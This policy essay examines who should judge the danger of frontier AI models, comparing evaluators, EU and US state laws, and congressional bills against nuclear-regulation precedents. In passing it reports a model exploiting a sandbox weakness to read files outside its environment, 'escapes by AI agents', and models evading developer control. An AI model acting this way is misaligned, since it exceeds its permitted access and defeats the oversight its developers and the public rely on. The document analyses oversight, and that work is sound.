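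In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one was the technical contact for METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. This is only their side of a dispute, and they may have broken rules that OpenAI had good reason to enforce. But if employees can't tell which conversations with outside experts are allowed, they will probably have fewer of them, and outsiders depend on those conversations to learn what to look for.

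### Private evaluators

Most outside testers work at a company's invitation, but they can still find things that its staff miss. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its isolated environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and rated it low in severity.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the access fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees,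 and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. They may, but OpenAI decides how far. The assessors can see sensitive models and training processes and can publish findings, subject to agreed rules on disclosure, but they cannot stop a release.

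### Governments

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models by agreement with the developers. They can publish their findings, but they don't license models, so a company that disliked the results could release its model anyway.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its code of practice for general AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code must send the European Commission a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test those models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw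 it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it would normally act only after the release.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and protect employees who report serious dangers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also summarize for that office the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little compared with the value of a leading model.

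New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these companies. As first passed, the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to remove the ban.

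| | Can it see inside information? | Can it test models? | Can it publish? | Can it refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | What companies share | By agreement | Yes | No |
| CAISI | What companies share | By agreement | Yes | No |
| Private evaluators | What companies share | By agreement | Yes, sometimes after company review | No |
| European Commission | Yes, on demand | Yes, on demand | Yes, except for confidential material | Not in advance, but it can order a withdrawal |
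| California | Incident reports and risk summaries | No | Yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports and company disclosures | No | Yearly reports | No |

No body in the table can veto a release in advance, and bills in Congress that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models have not passed. The power to punish companies also depends partly on what they write. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's law and as its public summary under the European code. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that framework, but the framework leaves the central question to the company's "holistic judgment". To show that OpenAI had broken its own rule on biological weapons, the state would have to prove that the company's judgment was outside what the framework allows, not just mistaken. The state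 has no power to test the model itself.

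## Do the lessons carry over to firms that build AI and judge its danger?

In 1974 Congress took the duty to promote nuclear power away from the officials who licensed reactors and gave it to another agency. Congress can dictate what OpenAI or Anthropic must test and publish, but it can't take away their interest in selling models, because they need the sales to pay for building them. A safety committee or a trust may make a company weigh danger more carefully, but the company still makes the decision and still needs revenue.

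The closest equivalent of structural separation is to move the judgement of danger outside the company, so the Department of Energy (DOE) is a better precedent than the AEC or MMS. DOE's critics wanted it to keep producing plutonium but have an outsider judge its plants, either an adviser like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board or a licensing agency like the NRC.

Some of the arguments that protected DOE do not help a company. A fine on a company takes money from its owners instead of just moving public money around, and nobody elected its managers. A company can also lose customers or lawsuits after an accident, so it has a reason to be careful that DOE mostly lacked. But DOE had no rival waiting to take its customers if it closed a plant for three months, while losing customers to a rival is often the first cost an AI company faces when it is cautious.

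### Who makes the comparison, and who resists it

AI companies have drawn the nuclear comparison themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for very powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency is an awkward model because its founding statute gives it a dual mandate too, to spread peaceful nuclear energy and to check that countries do not divert it to weapons. In the same period OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases was more careful about the nuclear comparison.

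Members of Congress tend to base their arguments about AI on other industries. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her first claim is not quite true, because DOE still polices most of its own nuclear work, but DOE's record supports her conclusion that the AI industry shouldn't police itself.

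In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI 2026). The groups cited the summer's escapes by AI agents and the accounts of whistleblowers. An escape is good evidence that a company's safeguards failed, but weaker evidence about who should judge them, since an outside examiner might have missed the same fault.

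Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, doubts that detailed government rules can work for AI, because the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than the law. He does not want companies to judge themselves either. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Others in the industry object even to outside checks, and complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data in an early draft of one bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

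Anthropic accepts outside evaluation but wants the government to have only narrow power to act on the results. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

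Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A reasonable argument for a narrow power is that officials could use a broad one against a company they disliked.

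The best case for letting an AI company judge the danger of its own model is that its staff know the model from watching it train and can repeat a test overnight. The company also avoids sharing secrets with outsiders, from whom a spy might steal them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company sometimes uses these advantages to stop work.

But these advantages mostly help developers find danger, and someone else could still decide what to do about it. Companies that apply to build reactors do most of their own safety analysis, and the NRC decides whether the analysis is good enough. AI developers could likewise keep running most of the tests even if they no longer made the final decision.

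### Expertise, measurement and speed

In 1957 the AEC objected that a separate regulator could not recruit good people. That objection weakened as the nuclear industry grew, but for AI it may get stronger with time. AI companies have the newest models before anyone else, and those models increasingly help them do research, so their lead over outside experts could widen.

Still, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if the government's testers have enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

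Scarce expertise is therefore only a weak reason to do without a regulator, but it is a reason to design one differently. An AI regulator would need access to the developers' models, including the ones they use for research, much as the NRC needed access to ERDA's laboratories. Without that access, it would have to ask the developers to explain their models, as MMS inspectors asked company employees to explain new equipment.

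Poor measurement is a more basic problem. Nuclear regulators faced it too, with the Fermi reactor and emergency cooling, but engineers could at least calculate how heat and water behave, make cautious assumptions and add backup equipment. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do in a situation they haven't tested.

That weakens the case for a regulator that enforces precise numerical limits but strengthens the case for an outside judge. The judge's own interests matter much more when the answer depends on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" than when it comes from an instrument that gives everyone the same reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". A safety case works better here than a checklist, because the company has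 to explain why it thinks the model is safe and an examiner can look for gaps in the explanation.

Freedman's competing verifiers would struggle with rare disasters for the same reason as the invented permit office. Developers would prefer a quick, cheap verifier to a more careful rival, and outcomes would not correct that mistake until after a disaster.

A regulator modelled closely on the NRC would struggle to keep up with AI developers. Between September and early November 2026, Anthropic judged three models against its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Even the NRC's fast review of TerraPower's construction permit took 18 months. At that pace, an agency would still be reviewing a model after its developer had replaced it.

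An AI regulator could approve a developer's testing methods in advance and begin examining a model while it trains, which might reduce the final review to a few weeks. A short deadline would again force a choice between quick and thorough reviews unless the agency had enough staff to do thorough ones quickly. The pace of development makes a bad decision harder to reverse without making the company a better judge. Millions of people can be using a new model within days, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights for anyone to copy.

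### Foreign rivals and a government that wants AI

Competition with China is one of the closest similarities between AI and the energy cases, because fear of the Soviet Union helped make the AEC impatient with safety questions. But competition does make long delays over modest risks harder to defend, because if foreign companies ignore a danger, American caution prevents only the accidents that American companies would have caused.

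Foreign competition does not justify letting the company decide whether to hurry, since the company profits from hurrying. A law could let the president override the regulator for national security reasons, provided the president did so publicly and took responsibility. The regulator would still make the ordinary decisions, in which no foreign rival is close enough to matter.

A more serious objection is that the government has its own interest in AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, sees this as government approval of releases in practice, although OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily.

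The Center for American Progress doubts how voluntary the agreement was. The government had already used export controls against Anthropic and acted against it in a dispute over a contract for classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such systems a day later. The Center argues that OpenAI took note of both episodes. This is a critic's reading of OpenAI's motives, but the government's conflict of interest is plain enough. A government that buys AI, wants the industry to grow and also controls releases can favour or punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

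The government's testers may be losing what independence they had. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, were informally answering to a White House office. Closer contact could help the White House act quickly on a dangerous result, but it could also let political staff discourage testers from recording one.

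This difference should change the design most. An outside judge who answers to the industry's chief promoter might be little better than the company, and people might trust the judge's verdict more than they should. Fixed terms may not help after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but Congress can still require written reasons and give courts a role. It can also leave room for outside judges who answer to different superiors, such as state regulators and the European Commission. The drawback is that companies would face some duplicated and conflicting demands, but no single official could stop all the others from acting on a safety problem.

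### One decision under five arrangements

An invented case shows how the decision to release a model can depend on who makes it. A company has finished a model, and its tests leave a 10 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons. Another three-month trial would show whether it has. Waiting would cost the company $2 billion and its customers another $1 billion in lost benefits. If the company releases a model that has crossed the threshold, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody uses it in an attack that does $5 trillion of damage. If the trial finds the danger first, the company can add safeguards that prevent the attack.

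The chance of an attack after an immediate release is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. The average damage is therefore $5 billion, more than the $3 billion that waiting costs, so the public is better off if the company waits. But the company is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that. Its average loss is 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion, far less than the $2 billion it would lose by waiting.

On these figures, waiting is worthwhile for the public if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 6 per cent, but for the company's owners only if it is above 40 per cent. Managers may also care about the victims, in which case they would wait at a lower probability than the owners would, but against the owners' financial interest.

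| Who judges | What the judge knows | What delay costs the judge | Who can refuse the release | Energy precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety board or trust | What company staff report | A share of the company's loss, if it owns shares | The board | The AEC's regulatory staff after 1961 |
| Auditor paid by the company | What the contract allows | Perhaps the next contract | The company | Audits of offshore safety management systems |
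| Government tester without a veto | What the company shares | Perhaps future access | The company | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
| Resident government evaluators | What they see for themselves | Little, apart from strained relations | Their agency, if the law lets it | The NRC's resident inspectors |
| Licensing agency | Whatever it demands before approval | Little, apart from complaints | The agency | The NRC |

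An internal board can act fastest, but it depends on staff to report the 10 per cent. A foundation that owned a quarter of the company would bear about $500 million of the loss from waiting. A trust without shares would lose nothing directly, though it would still have to keep the company in business. The AEC's chief regulator had a similar problem after 1961 because he reported to commissioners who wanted reactors built.

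Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but it would not by itself stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year. Congress's auditors had a related doubt about the study that the offshore safety bureau, BSEE, commissioned of itself. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. In the invented case, an attack would do far more than $1 billion of damage, but officials might not consider a one-in-a-thousand chance "imminent", so the release would probably go ahead. A regulator could remove much of the conflict of interest by collecting the fees itself and assigning an auditor to each company.

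A government tester without a veto could publish the 10 per cent figure and embarrass the company into waiting. The Safety Board's first decade shows that this can work, but it fails if the tester can't get the information it needs, and the Board now has trouble getting records from DOE. Similarly, an AI company that disliked a tester's report could release the model anyway and offer less access next time.

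Resident evaluators would not have to rely on the company's summary. They might learn that the testing team privately put the chance at 20 per cent, or that it had dropped a test that was going badly. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at reactors for much the same reason. But an inspector who works among the same people for years may come to sympathise with them, as happened at the MMS office in Lake Charles. Rotating the evaluators and temporarily barring them from taking jobs at the companies would reduce this danger. The evaluators also need an agency that can act on what they find.

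Under a licensing agency, nobody can use a model until the company shows that it is safe enough, so doubt counts against release. The agency can still give in, as the AEC did over the Fermi permit. It can also be too strict. If the chance of crossing the threshold were only 2 per cent, the average damage would be $1 billion, and a three-month delay costing $3 billion would be a mistake. An agency that expected blame only for attacks would probably insist on the delay anyway.

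A licensing agency with resident evaluators would have both the best information and the power to refuse a license, much as the NRC does with reactors. Its worst fault would be that it could ignore what people lose by waiting, a fault critics also find in the NRC. Congress could require the agency to publish an estimate of that loss with each refusal, made by someone other than the applicant.

### Three bills and one department

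*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
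|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main powers | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Must approve an advanced model before release | Sets binding standards and can block a release |
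| Closest arrangement | Outside auditors, with a government veto in reserve | Licensing agency | Resident evaluators, with a government veto |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). This threshold would spare small companies the cost of compliance. But the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't measure its danger, and a developer with better methods might build a dangerous model below the threshold.

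Under the July version, the largest developers would publish their own safety frameworks and submit to outside audits, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The government would license the auditors, and GAO would report each year on whether they were staying independent of the industry. That report is a sensible precaution against capture, but without a binding federal standard, auditors might have little to check a company against except its own promises. In the invented case, they could confirm that the company had measured the 10 per cent correctly and followed its framework, but the framework itself allowed the release.

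The new office would also have a heavy workload. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, lists duties such as licensing the auditors, reviewing incident reports, revising the bill's coverage and advising the commerce secretary on emergency orders to suspend training or deployment. If this work outgrows the staff, backlogs could build up as they did at MMS.

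Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. That may be an improvement. When officials hold up a model by private request, as with GPT-5.6, outsiders don't know what standard they applied. A statute could state the standard and let a company appeal a refusal.

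The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in moving the judgement of danger out of the company, though it is still only a discussion draft. Government evaluators would test models both before a company's own employees used them and before release. Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, described its purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes".

It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. If evaluators fell behind, the government could slow developers until the evaluators caught up. But nobody has a reliable measure of how fast capabilities are growing, so the regulator would need a lot of discretion, and companies would have good reason to fight over how the regulator used it.

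Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. In the invented case, liability would make the company take account of the first $500 billion of damage but not the other $4.5 trillion, so liability could not replace a power to refuse. The draft's weakest point is timing, because although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

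All three bills put the regulator under a superior with a promotional role. Federal law requires the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. In January 2026 the department relaxed its review of exports of two advanced AI chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the White House official for AI, David Sacks, defended the wider policy partly by arguing that strict controls cost American companies revenue. He also made the strategic argument that exports would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. He may have been right, but the department had to weigh sales against security, and it would have to do so again whenever a profitable model looked dangerous.

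This arrangement resembles the Interior Department's after 2011, when leasing and safety were under one superior, though a law would make the AI regulator harder to abolish than BSEE was. But under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary personally holds the power to block a release. The MONITOR Act would give one department both the strongest power over AI models and a duty to promote the companies that make them, making that department more like the AEC than the NRC.

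The practical reasons to choose Commerce are that it already has the government's main AI testing centre and that a new agency would take time to build. The U.S. Senate's earlier *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, whose title makes its promotional aim clear, also put an AI safety office there. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have moved the testing centre out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement agency, and given it some regulatory powers (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). That would have separated the centre from the scientists who write voluntary standards while leaving it under the commerce secretary.

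A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers submit their most powerful models to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's laboratories have expertise in weapons and secrecy. The department would also be judging other people's products, which is easier to do honestly than judging its own. But its recent rush to start private test reactors by July 4 suggests that it can favour other people's products too.

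An independent commission would have no trade to promote, even if the president could dismiss its members. Commissioners can also dissent in public, as Thomas Murray did over the Fermi permit. If Congress prefers to put the new office in the Commerce Department, it could let the office's head block a model directly and require the secretary to publish reasons for overruling that decision. Without such a rule, officials could settle safety disputes in private, as they now can at the merged offshore agency.

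While Congress considers the bills, the White House has chosen the weaker arrangement of outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them.
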